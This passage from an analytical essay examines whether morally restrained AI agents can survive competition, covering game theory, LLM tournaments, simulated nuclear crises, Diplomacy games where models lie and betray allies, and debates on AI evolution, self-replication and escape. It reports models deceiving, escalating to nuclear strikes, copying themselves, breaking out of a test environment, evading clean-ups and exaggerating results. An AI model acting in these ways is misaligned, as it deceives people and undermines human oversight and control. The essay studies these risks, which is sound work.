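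The game also assumes that losers recover and play again. Suppose instead that two agents share an income of 4 per period, and that either can try to destroy the other. If the attack succeeds, the attacker keeps the whole income from then on. If it fails, the attacker is destroyed. With a 51% chance of success, attacking brings an average of 2.04 per period and sharing brings 2, so a maximizer of expected wealth attacks. If it took the same gamble against ten rivals in turn, it would have about a 0.1% chance of surviving them all. But unlike a losing bet on a coin, every fight leaves a winner, so a restrained agent might outlast most maximizers and then face one that has taken the income of all the others.

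### Agents that fight back

Maynard Smith and Price also considered "retaliators", which share with peaceful agents but fight back against anyone who attacks them. In a population of retaliators everyone gains 2. If an attacker wins with probability p, it gains on average

4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10,

which is more than 2 only if p is above 86%. At even odds a hawk loses 3 per meeting and dies out.

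Whether peaceful agents survive therefore depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence. It also depends on how much damage a defeat does. If the damage were 1 instead of 10, attacking would be worthwhile whenever the attacker won more than 60% of the time. Finally, the defender must be permitted to respond. Otherwise, an attacker takes the prize without risk, however good the defences are.

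When moving first is a large advantage, even two peaceful agents may end up fighting. If whoever strikes first wins 80% of the time, striking first gains 1.2 on average, and two agents that trust each other do better by sharing. But an agent that waits and is attacked loses 7.2, so it does better to strike first if it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that the other will strike. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Neighbours have no such fear of an agent that visibly cannot strike first, and at these odds they also do better by sharing with it than by attacking it.

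A moral option to hold back doesn't weaken an agent's defences, because the agent never has to use it. It can share with peaceful neighbours and fight back against the rest. It may even be free to strike first if it is convinced that an attack is coming. The effect of a constraint depends on what it forbids:

- A constraint against striking first turns an agent into a retaliator, which does badly only if first strikes are nearly always decisive.
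- A constraint against deception rules out decoys and false promises but leaves the agent free to use force in its own defence.
- A constraint against harming anyone may turn it into a dove.
- A rule that people must approve every response can have the same effect if attacks are over in seconds.

Being free to fight back is not enough to deter an attacker, though. At even odds, a retaliator loses 3 on average by fighting and nothing by retreating. An agent that maximizes its own payoff and decides each encounter separately will retreat, and attackers who expect this will keep attacking. A maximizer of impartial good has even more reason to retreat, since the two sides lose a combined 6 by fighting, while retreat leaves the prize for someone to use. Either maximizer could resist if it counted the later attacks that resistance would prevent. An agent that doesn't have to maximize could simply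 keep to a policy of resisting. Scheffler's rule, applied to each encounter separately, wouldn't permit this, because the agent gains nothing for itself by fighting. A developer would have to write in a broader permission.

### Cooperative models in a repeated game

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested how language models fare when success determines how many copies they leave. The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the exchange of goods between honest agents and cheats. Two cooperators earn 3 points each, two cheats earn 1 each, and a cheat that meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. The models were told to maximize their total score, and they knew the probability that the match would end after each round.

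Six of the seven tournaments started with 24 agents: two copies each of ten simple programs, an OpenAI model and a Google model. Each agent played every other agent once, for a total of 276 matches. Copies of the more successful types then replaced some copies of the less successful ones, and the new population played again, for five phases in all.

When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, the more advanced OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, cooperated 88% of the time and grew from two copies to three, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two. At 25%, the number of copies of each model didn't change. At 75%, Gemini cooperated on 2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini on 96%. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, and Gemini had 16 of the 24 places by the fifth.

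Cooperating earns more points than cheating only if the match is likely to last. Tit for tat is a program that cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. When each round against it has a 10% chance of being the last, an agent that always cooperates earns about 29 points on average, and one that always cheats earns about 14. When the chance is 75%, the match lasts only 1.3 rounds on average, and the cooperator earns 4 points while the cheat earns 5.3. GPT-4o mini's output included a prediction that the match would probably end, but still gave the possibility of building trust as a reason to cooperate.

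Gemini's victory left it scoring fewer points. The other eight survivors were copies of a program that also cheats on its first move, so nearly every agent ended up earning 1 point a move, whereas agents in a population of cooperators would have earned 3.

Forgiveness was not always a handicap. The seventh tournament started with four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and two programs, and each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. After a partner had cheated it, Claude cooperated in the next round 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Claude still grew to five copies, while Gemini finished with six and GPT-4o mini with three.

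Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and their rule for assigning copies squared each type's relative score, which exaggerates small differences. Over the whole 75% tournament, Gemini averaged 2.21 points a move and GPT-4o mini 2.17. GPT-4o mini was also not exercising a moral option, since it had instructions to maximize and followed them badly. An agent with such an option could have cheated as soon as it saw that the match would be short.

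### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a contest closer to war, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On every turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Territory then shifted towards whichever side had escalated further, and a side won if its lead grew large enough.

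Restraint badly hurt GPT-5.2 in the nine games without a deadline. It usually announced mild actions and carried them out, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of its games against other models. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline. In the 12 games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every one it played and won six out of eight against other models, while Claude won two out of six.

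Restraint was much less dangerous when both players were restrained. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns, although one slowly lost territory. Two copies of Claude playing each other were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game had ended by the seventh.

GPT-5.2 behaved rather like an agent with a moral option, holding back until defeat was close and then attacking. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then ordered a series of nuclear strikes on the 19th. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made the model reluctant to escalate but that a deadline could override this reluctance, though outsiders can't confirm this. Restraint that gives way when an agent is about to lose protects it from certain defeat, but other people can't rely on that restraint when the stakes are highest.

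Claude's results suggest that refusing only the most destructive act may put an agent at little disadvantage. Claude used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games but never chose all-out nuclear war, and it won more games than either rival. The tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks came in games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, so no opponent beat Claude by launching one. Two of those attacks were accidents, because the simulation sometimes made an action more extreme than the player had chosen.

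Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, and no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. Models had little reason to back down under the scoring rule, because a player that escalated less than its opponent automatically lost territory, and the game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. Restrained players also had no allies to call on. Each deadline came with its own scenario, so 21 games aren't enough to tell how much of GPT-5.2's change was due to the deadline itself.

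A smaller experiment suggests that instructions to win may matter more than the models' dispositions. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the players invent moves instead of choosing from a list, so they don't know which difference from Payne's design mattered. If it was the goal, giving an AI permission not to win could make it much safer, though it could still lose territory to a rival with orders to win.

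### Betrayal and coalitions

With more than two players, the victims of an aggressor can join forces. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of beating one retaliator, but only a 20% chance if a third agent helps the retaliator. The attacker then loses 7.2 on average. Even if it lost only 1 when defeated, it would break even on average, and it would do better to share. The third agent has a reason to help if it expects to be the next target, though it would prefer that another agent do the fighting.

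Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, depends on such alliances. Seven powers negotiate in public and private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and the first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Each unit has a strength of 1, plus 1 for every unit that supports it. A lone unit can't overpower a lone defender, so attackers often need an ally's help.

In June 2025, the media company Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, a project in which language models played all seven powers in the game Diplomacy. Eighteen models took part, playing dozens of games according to Lacort and Alfaro's *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play*. The company concluded that the models that did best had learned to lie and betray. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* describes a game in which OpenAI's o3 organized a coalition against Germany when Gemini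 2.5 Pro seemed likely to win. o3 secretly kept Germany from being eliminated, then turned on the others and won. The Claude models kept cooperating even when they needed to deceive others to survive.

The Claude models acted as if they were under a constraint. An agent with a moral option could have kept its alliances for most of the game and broken one when its survival was at stake. Permission can also make deception more common. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a resource game in which AI agents announced what they would do next and could then attack each other. Explicit permission to lie raised the share of false announcements from 44% without it to 65%. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another.

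Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, ran more controlled games. Each model they compared played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral Small, a small model from the French company Mistral. In a separate test, Devstral Small won three games out of ten as France with ordinary instructions and nine out of ten with instructions to play aggressively. The aggressive instructions mainly discouraged the model from leaving its units idle and explained how to support an attack, so it may have won more because it played better, not because it was more ruthless.

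Duffy and colleagues also tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. The models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. Moonshot's Kimi K2 broke the most, and it was one of the two strongest players in the main comparison, along with o3, which stayed on good terms with its neighbours even when it had a large army. o3 scored slightly higher than Kimi K2 when players could negotiate, a difference that could easily be chance, but its lead was nearly five times as large when they couldn't. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships had made it reluctant to take its allies' territory. If so, o3 made fewer conquests because of those relationships, but it still did at least as well as the model that broke the most promises.

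For almost every model, relationships with other powers worsened as it gained supply centres. This gives weaker players some protection, but they were reacting to a rival's size and not only its conduct, so a restrained agent that grows large may also face a coalition. The coalition o3 organized against Germany also shows that the organizer may become the next threat.

Winning at Diplomacy also takes tactical skill, so it is hard to tell how much a model gains from ruthlessness. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) discusses Cicero, a Meta system that dominated human players over 40 online games in 2022, although negotiation was not its strength. The game also rewards betrayal more than most real alliances do, because only one power can win outright and nobody can punish the winner afterward for how it won.

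### Surprise, endurance and mutual destruction

Coalitions and retaliation don't help a restrained agent if the first strike ends the conflict. In *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, played 54 two-player matches on a partly hidden map. A race to launch a nuclear weapon decided 78% of the matches played under the later, consistent version of the rules. Typically one side launched once and the other never did. Players accepted an offer of peace only once. The paper attributes this largely to the rules, which kept launches secret until they took effect, and to instructions that told the models to seek victory. Under such rules, by the time an agent has proof of an attack, it has lost, whether a constraint kept it from striking first or it chose not to.

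In other conflicts, the side that gives up last wins, and an agent that cares about fewer people can hold out longer. Suppose two sides are in a standoff over a prize worth 4. Each day, each side loses 1 and the bystanders on each side lose another 1. An agent that counts only its own losses might stay for up to four days. An agent that gives the bystanders on its side equal weight would stay for at most two. A maximizer of impartial good might not stay at all if its rival would use the prize just as well. An agent with an agent-centred prerogative can hold out longer than the maximizer of impartial good, but not as long as an agent that ignores bystanders.

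The threat of mutual destruction deters ruthless agents as well as restrained ones. If both sides can still strike back after suffering a first strike, moving first is no longer decisive. If each side loses 10 in every fight, even a winner that gains 4 ends up 6 worse off, so any agent that wants to keep what it has should avoid fighting. A restrained agent can benefit from this deterrence without ever attacking, as long as its rivals believe it would retaliate. The threat fails against an agent that doesn't mind being destroyed or expects its backups to survive. Backups that an attacker can't reach also protect the defender, so they might make conflict less decisive without making it less common.

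### From games to real conflicts

These experiments support one prediction of the hawk-dove game, that agents that predictably hold back and don't fight back lose to aggressive ones. They provide less evidence about agents that refrain from attacking but defend themselves fully, because none of the experiments compared such an agent with an equally skilled maximizer. The models differed in ability as well as in restraint.

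The rules also settle much of the outcome in advance. A state that wins territory with nuclear weapons must then deal with fallout, sanctions and frightened neighbours, but a player in a game that ends on turn 20 faces no consequences after that turn. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that in open-ended war games a language model may determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Escalation then works if the model acting as referee predicts that it will. Matlin thinks such games can expose dangerous behaviour but can't show that a system is safe to use.

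Today's governments also don't leave decisions to use nuclear weapons to an AI alone. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of these decisions. But Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI could still help start a nuclear war by speeding up a crisis and overwhelming leaders with information. A restrained adviser might then help the state that uses it, if it gives leaders time to discover that a supposed attack is a false alarm. In most of these games, though, a player that waited gained nothing, because its opponent really was about to attack.

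## Whether AI systems evolve by natural selection or are bred by the people who choose them

An agent that earns less than its rivals, or loses a fight with them, can still spread if people prefer it. People currently decide which AI models to train, install, copy and switch off, much as farmers decide which sheepdogs to breed. A wolf that spares a sheep goes hungry and may raise fewer cubs, but farmers feed and breed sheepdogs that leave sheep alone. The prospects of restrained AI agents therefore depend partly on whether AI systems evolve by natural selection, as wolves do, or are bred by people, as sheepdogs are.

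### The argument that selection favours selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition is likely to produce selfish AIs even if many developers want something else. His first premise is that natural selection will act on AI. It needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970:

- Individuals differ from one another.
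- Later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Some variants spread more than others.

Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three conditions for natural selection. In his view, companies will give their agents different goals and rules. Developers will reuse old designs and data in new models, and imitate whatever works for their competitors. Some agents will spread more than others because they are more useful, only seem more useful, or are hard to switch off.

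His second premise is that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own traits at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Suppose one company tells its agent not to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is advantageous.

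Animals do sometimes help each other, but Hendrycks doubts that the reasons would extend to AIs and people. Some animals help those that return the favour, and people may have little to offer AIs that are better than them at everything. Animals also help their relatives. According to a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative when

r × b > c,

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. For a full sister r is one half, so helping her pays if she gains more than twice what the helper loses. An AI and a person aren't related at all, so r is zero and no benefit is large enough. For two copies of the same model r is one, so this kind of selection could even lead AIs to favour each other over people.

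Hendrycks concludes that if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. But the comparison between the two companies' agents leaves out the better terms that suppliers may offer an agent they trust. The comparison also counts only against moral constraints, not moral options, because an agent that is permitted not to maximize can still maximize.

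Lewontin's conditions also leave open which traits will spread. George Price, whose work with Maynard Smith led to the hawk-dove game, found an equation that separates two influences:

change in average trait = cov(w, z) ÷ W + E(w × d) ÷ W.

Let z be 1 for a restrained agent and 0 for any other, so the average of z is the share of agents that are restrained. Let w be the number of copies an agent leaves, W the average of w, and d the average change in z between an agent and its copies. The first term, which depends on the covariance of w and z, gives the effect of some agents being copied more than others. The second, which depends on the average (E) of w times d, gives the effect of changes between generations, such as retraining.

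Suppose half of all agents show restraint, and they leave 9 copies for every 10 that the others leave. The restrained share then falls from 50% to 47.4%. If developers retrain 5% of the other agents' copies to show restraint, the share returns to 50%. If customers prefer restrained agents enough to copy them more than the others, the share rises without retraining. Hendrycks's conclusion requires that restrained agents leave fewer copies and that developers do too little to offset this, but the three conditions don't establish either claim.

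### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. The broad meaning covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including dog breeding. The narrow meaning covers only blind selection, in which nobody picks the winners. They argue that only blind selection gives a general reason to expect selfishness.

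People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and have often killed dogs that attacked people or stopped those dogs from breeding. The dogs differed in disposition, inherited their dispositions and left unequal numbers of puppies, so the process met all three conditions and still produced the opposite of selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated as long as people control its reproduction. AI meets this definition because people decide which models to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. AI also evolves less blindly than animals do, because developers borrow ideas from unrelated systems, redesign large parts of a system at once, and can partly foresee what a change will do.

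One of Hendrycks's own examples fits this account. Web browsers evolved quickly under fierce competition, which favoured the browser that served its users better. Microsoft had made Internet Explorer hard to avoid, but it still lost to Chrome because users found it slow, unstable and insecure.

Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Some breeders have wanted vicious dogs, and an army might breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible.

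Breeding AI agents for obedience may not make them restrained. A shopkeeper's obedient agent will start a price war when told to. Selection for obedience protects the shopkeeper from the agent, but it protects a rival shop only if the shopkeeper wants to spare it. It may also work against moral options, because an agent that is free not to do what its owner wants is less obedient than one that isn't.

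An agent that understood what its breeders were looking for might also pretend to be tame, hiding its selfishness until they had copied it widely. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the agent is already selfish, which is what the argument from evolution should explain. For evolution to cause the selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish and deceptive than the last without developers noticing the change and selecting against it.

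That answer is less convincing for dishonesty that doesn't require a selfish motive. Suppose some shop agents slightly exaggerate the sales they bring in. If owners believe the figures, they will install more of those agents, whether or not the agents care about being copied. The exaggeration can then grow from one version to the next as long as owners can't easily check the figures.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

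In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels drew a similar distinction but were much more worried. In their "breeder" scenarios, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection happens in an open environment without anyone directing it. One example is Tierra, an artificial world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there, though the programs stayed inside a closed system.

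Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving towards the second kind of scenario. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write new versions of them, and tests the results. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that researchers chose the tests, and that an agent's score on them largely determines whether the system makes new versions of it. On that account, the system is still a breeding programme, no matter how much of the work the software does.

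Boudry also disagrees with Müller and colleagues about what breeding AI for intelligence will do. Farmers have mostly bred plants and animals for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which don't make them harder to control. Müller and colleagues argue that people will breed AI for intelligence, the ability that keeps people in charge. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill alone doesn't create a wish to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent that runs a business can spend money, hire help and rent computers, so greater skill gives it more ways to do harm if its goals are wrong.

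Control over reproduction is also partly decentralized, because anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour. Müller and colleagues think this resembles an ecosystem more than a farm. Boudry points out that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders with different tastes, and argues that such variety makes AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type. However, most firms want profit, so if restraint costs them money, thousands of independent buyers may all select against it.

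Even if AI companies select for docility, social media platforms may prefer agents that keep people online, and criminals may prefer agents that break into computers. Boudry says that this is still breeding, and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. Whether it is called breeding or natural selection makes little difference to a restrained agent, which loses share either way. The distinction matters more to anyone who wants to change the outcome, because laws and public pressure can influence a company's choices but not blind selection.

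In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that breeding itself can go wrong, because breeders can test only what an AI does and may miss rare disasters. If an agent fails catastrophically in one task out of 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 tests will miss it. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts some risk but notes that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genes. Mistakes in dog breeding are easier to survive, though, because a dog with a hidden flaw may bite one person, whereas a million copies of a model can share a flaw and encounter its trigger on the same day.

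Boudry also makes a more basic objection: current models have no interests of their own. A moth with deceptive markings benefits from fooling birds, because moths that fool birds leave more offspring. A language model that misleads someone gains nothing comparable, he argues, since its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This seems too strong. Even if a model wants nothing, when people reward a false answer because it looks right, training makes similar answers more likely, and if customers prefer the resulting model, developers will build on it.

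Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a fuller account of why AI might lack such interests. Living things die unless they keep feeding and repairing themselves, and evolution has given them drives that help them survive. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids being poisoned without having to think about survival. Language models produce answers for people and take their goals from users' instructions, so Heylighen argues that they have no drive to preserve themselves, dominate or compete for resources. He thinks the real difficulty is getting them to apply the human values they have absorbed from text.

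Selection could do harm even if AI systems had no selfish drives. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) lists Ramsey and Tao's *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* (2026) among the warnings about uncontrolled evolution. The simulated market in *LLM Evolution* charged agents for the length of their answers, and accuracy collapsed although no agent knew about the charge. Restraint could disappear in the same way if it happened to accompany a trait that buyers disliked, such as slowness.

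Both sides want to stop anyone from releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry distrusts that principle because fear of nuclear power and genetically modified crops has led to many deaths, but he thinks the danger from self-replicating agents is real enough to justify a ban. They disagree about how close AI is to reproducing without people's permission.

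### How people could stop being the breeders

Three changes would weaken people's control over which agents become common: agents could copy themselves, pay their own way, or choose their successors.

Some AI systems can already copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues (2025), in which systems did so without explicit instructions, and *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026), in which models did so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues don't regard this as evolution yet. The copies would also have to differ, pass on their differences, and survive or spread at different rates because of them. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so they barely evolve.

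A reader's comment on *What Does AI Want?* describes an incident in which agents running OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such an incident shows that people can lose control over where an agent runs. But for natural selection to take over, escaped agents would also have to keep themselves running and leave descendants.

To copy themselves, AI agents would need computing power, which they could steal or buy. Suppose an agent pays $100 a month for its own servers and must save another $100 to start a copy. If it earns $110 a month, it can copy itself every ten months. A restrained agent that earns $105 needs twenty months, because it saves half as much. After five years, the first agent has become 64 agents and the second has become 8, although each restrained agent earns only 4.5% less. When profit margins are thin, a small cost of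 restraint can greatly slow copying.

Self-supporting agents are still partly subject to human choice as long as their customers are people. If customers would pay an extra $5 a month for an agent they trusted, the restrained agent would keep up with a maximizing one. Human influence fades when the customers are other AI agents, when the money comes from theft, or when customers can't see how an agent treats anyone else. Heylighen's reassuring argument about today's models also wouldn't extend to an agent that stops running when its account is empty, because such an agent has begun to resemble a living thing that must feed itself.

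Finally, AI systems could design the next generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a form of evolution in which a system's traits spread partly through its success in designing and promoting its descendants. At first, people would still decide which systems received computing power, and therefore which lineages grew. But they might allocate computing power by results alone and let the AI decide how its successors achieved those results.

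Boudry and Friederich doubt that even this would be blind evolution, because intelligent systems could plan their successors just as human engineers do, which would make the AIs the breeders. A profit-maximizing AI would choose the successor it expected to make the most money. An agent with a moral option could choose a restrained successor even if it would perform worse, but it would be equally permitted to choose a ruthless one. Making restraint last through many generations would require a constraint on how agents design their successors.

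Agents that escaped human control might stay mild for a while. A reader of Boudry's earlier essay notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. AI agents could likewise inherit restraint from their developers, but they could also go through many generations quickly, so the restraint might not last long. In the example of agents that pay for their own servers, restrained agents fall from half of the population to a ninth in five years.

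Such agents would also be hard to remove. Suppose 1,000 of a million copies are good at hiding, and each clean-up destroys half of those and 99% of the rest. After two clean-ups, about 350 copies remain, and 71% of them are good at hiding. If these survivors multiply, the next million will be much harder to find. Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes behind the warning, reports that, for the same reason, the researchers who issued it want human control over AI reproduction to be complete.

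Boudry expects a long contest rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either winning, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He adds that feral agents would have to compete with tame ones built to hunt them down. But *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of his essay published in Quillette, points out that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. If feral agents proved as persistent as the other diseases, people would have to live with them, and the tame agents would need permission to fight back.

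Nobody has yet settled how to tell when AI systems have gone from being bred to evolving by natural selection. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds and should assess the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. A model that is harmless when it answers questions might be risky when someone gives it a bank account, access to its own code and permission to rent servers.

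### What people select for

While people breed AI systems, restrained agents can survive even if restraint puts them at a disadvantage, provided people want restraint and can recognize it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that reproduce less in the short run if they help people. People can compensate them by restoring them after failures or giving them extra resources. Selection can then favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because it grows faster in the long run than either behaviour alone. But if people reward the wrong systems too often, selection favours no helpfulness at all, even when AI systems can't recover from failures without human help.

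A simpler example shows why accuracy matters. Suppose a helpful agent would leave 90 copies of itself and an unhelpful one 100, and people add 25 copies for each agent they judge to be helpful. If they judge correctly with probability a, helpful agents receive on average 25 × (2a − 1) more of these added copies than unhelpful ones. This makes up for the 10 copies they lose by being helpful only if people are right more than 70% of the time. At 60% accuracy, people reward so many unhelpful agents that helpful ones gain an advantage of only 5 copies and still leave fewer overall.

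People may also not want an agent to be restrained, since the benefits of restraint often go to someone other than the buyer. Suppose one shop agent earns its owner $110 a month and costs neighbouring shops $30, while another earns $100 and harms nobody. The second is better overall by $20 a month, but an owner who looks only at the shop's income will choose the first. People bred dogs not to bite their owners partly because owners noticed when they were bitten, but they have less reason to breed agents that avoid harming strangers.

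Some evidence suggests that people are more willing to let a machine behave badly for them than to order each bad act. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, summarize experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025) in which people delegated tasks to machines. Participants asked for more dishonesty when they could set a general goal or supply training examples than when they had to specify each action. Machines also carried out fully unethical instructions much more often than human delegates did.

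These results suggest how a market could select for dishonesty without anyone asking for it outright, though they don't show which agents people would buy. An owner who would never tell an agent to lie to customers may still tell it to maximize sales, and keep whichever agent sells the most. The owner then replaces an honest agent for selling less, without ever having to decide whether lying is acceptable.

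Developers already offer different degrees of restriction. According to Ao and Wu, OpenAI and Anthropic combine fixed rules with behaviour that customers can adjust, while xAI puts more emphasis on user control. A large customer may object to a developer's limits, as in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department over military use. A supplier with fewer limits may then win that customer's business, though other customers may think better of a supplier that keeps its limits.

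### A moral AI that destroys its own market

In Ao and Wu's own model, a constrained agent can attract buyers and still disappear. Two people meet once, and each either cooperates or cheats. The payoffs are the same as in the language models' tournaments. Each person gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. "Conditional cooperators" also get satisfaction worth 3 when both cooperate. Nobody can see anyone else's type.

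For a conditional cooperator, cooperating is worth 6 if the other person cooperates and 0 if not, while cheating is worth 5 if the other person cooperates and 1 if not. She therefore cooperates only if she thinks the other person is at least 50% likely to. If fewer than half of people are conditional cooperators, everyone cheats and earns 1.

Suppose each person sends an AI agent, and both people can see which kind the other has chosen before they act. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI leaves its user free to cooperate or cheat. A conditional cooperator will cooperate with a moral AI because she prefers 6 to 5, but a selfish person will cheat it.

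Someone who switches to the moral AI therefore gains 5 when she meets a conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI, since both now cooperate instead of cheating. When she meets a selfish person, she loses 1. If x is the share of conditional cooperators and nobody else has switched, switching is worthwhile for her when

5x > 1 − x,

which means when x is more than one sixth. Selfish people never switch, because they would give up the chance to cheat.

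If conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population, 70% of them choose the moral AI. Average earnings, excluding the extra satisfaction, are then as follows.

| | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with a moral AI | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperators with an unconstrained AI | 1.56 |
| Selfish people | 2.12 |

Everyone earns more than the 1 they would earn without AI, but selfish people gain the most. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more gradually becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. As it falls, the moral AI becomes less attractive. When conditional cooperators make up 20% of the population, only a fifth of them use it. When their share nears one sixth, hardly anyone uses it, and everyone cheats and earns 1 again. The population now has fewer conditional cooperators than before the moral AI arrived.

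Hendrycks expects constrained agents to lose because they have fewer ways to win. In this model, people want the agent because it is constrained, but the constraint fails because it also benefits the people who exploit it.

If people can identify each other's AI only 80% of the time, the moral AI is less useful and conditional cooperators abandon it sooner, so their share stops falling at about 21% instead of 17%. The model's closest equivalent to an agent with a moral option is a moral AI that leaves its user free to cheat 10% of the time. Others still trust this AI enough to cooperate, and its user sometimes gets to exploit them. This makes it more popular, and the share of conditional cooperators falls further, to about 15.5%.

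The decline need not happen if people can refuse to deal with each other. Everyone, including selfish people, might then choose the moral AI and turn away anyone who doesn't. They would all earn 3, so neither type would gain on the other. Ao and Wu show that this outcome is possible but not certain, because selfish people still earn more in other stable outcomes.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people meet at random and only once, so they can't build reputations. The moral AI is also unusually easy to exploit, since it cooperates even with an agent that is about to cheat it. A developer could instead sell an agent that, like Tennenholtz's matching programs, cooperates only with agents under the same constraint and cheats all others. Selfish people would have a reason to buy it too, because its users would earn 3 from each other and lose nothing to cheaters.

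## What experiments find when AI agents are selected for success

Researchers can put AI agents in competition, copy the successful ones and watch how behaviour changes. In some of these experiments, agents became less accurate or less honest within a few rounds. In others, cooperative agents did better than selfish ones. The results depend mainly on what the environment rewards and on whether agents can tell which partners cooperate.

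### A market that charged for long answers

Pilgrim and colleagues ran the simplest of these experiments, a simulated market in which accuracy collapsed although no agent knew why. Each run had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

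In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In another, errors were free, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI companies usually bill by. An agent that used 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation of that agent's prompt for the replacement. In a third version, without payments, the program removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors. The averages over ten runs of each version were as follows.

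| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

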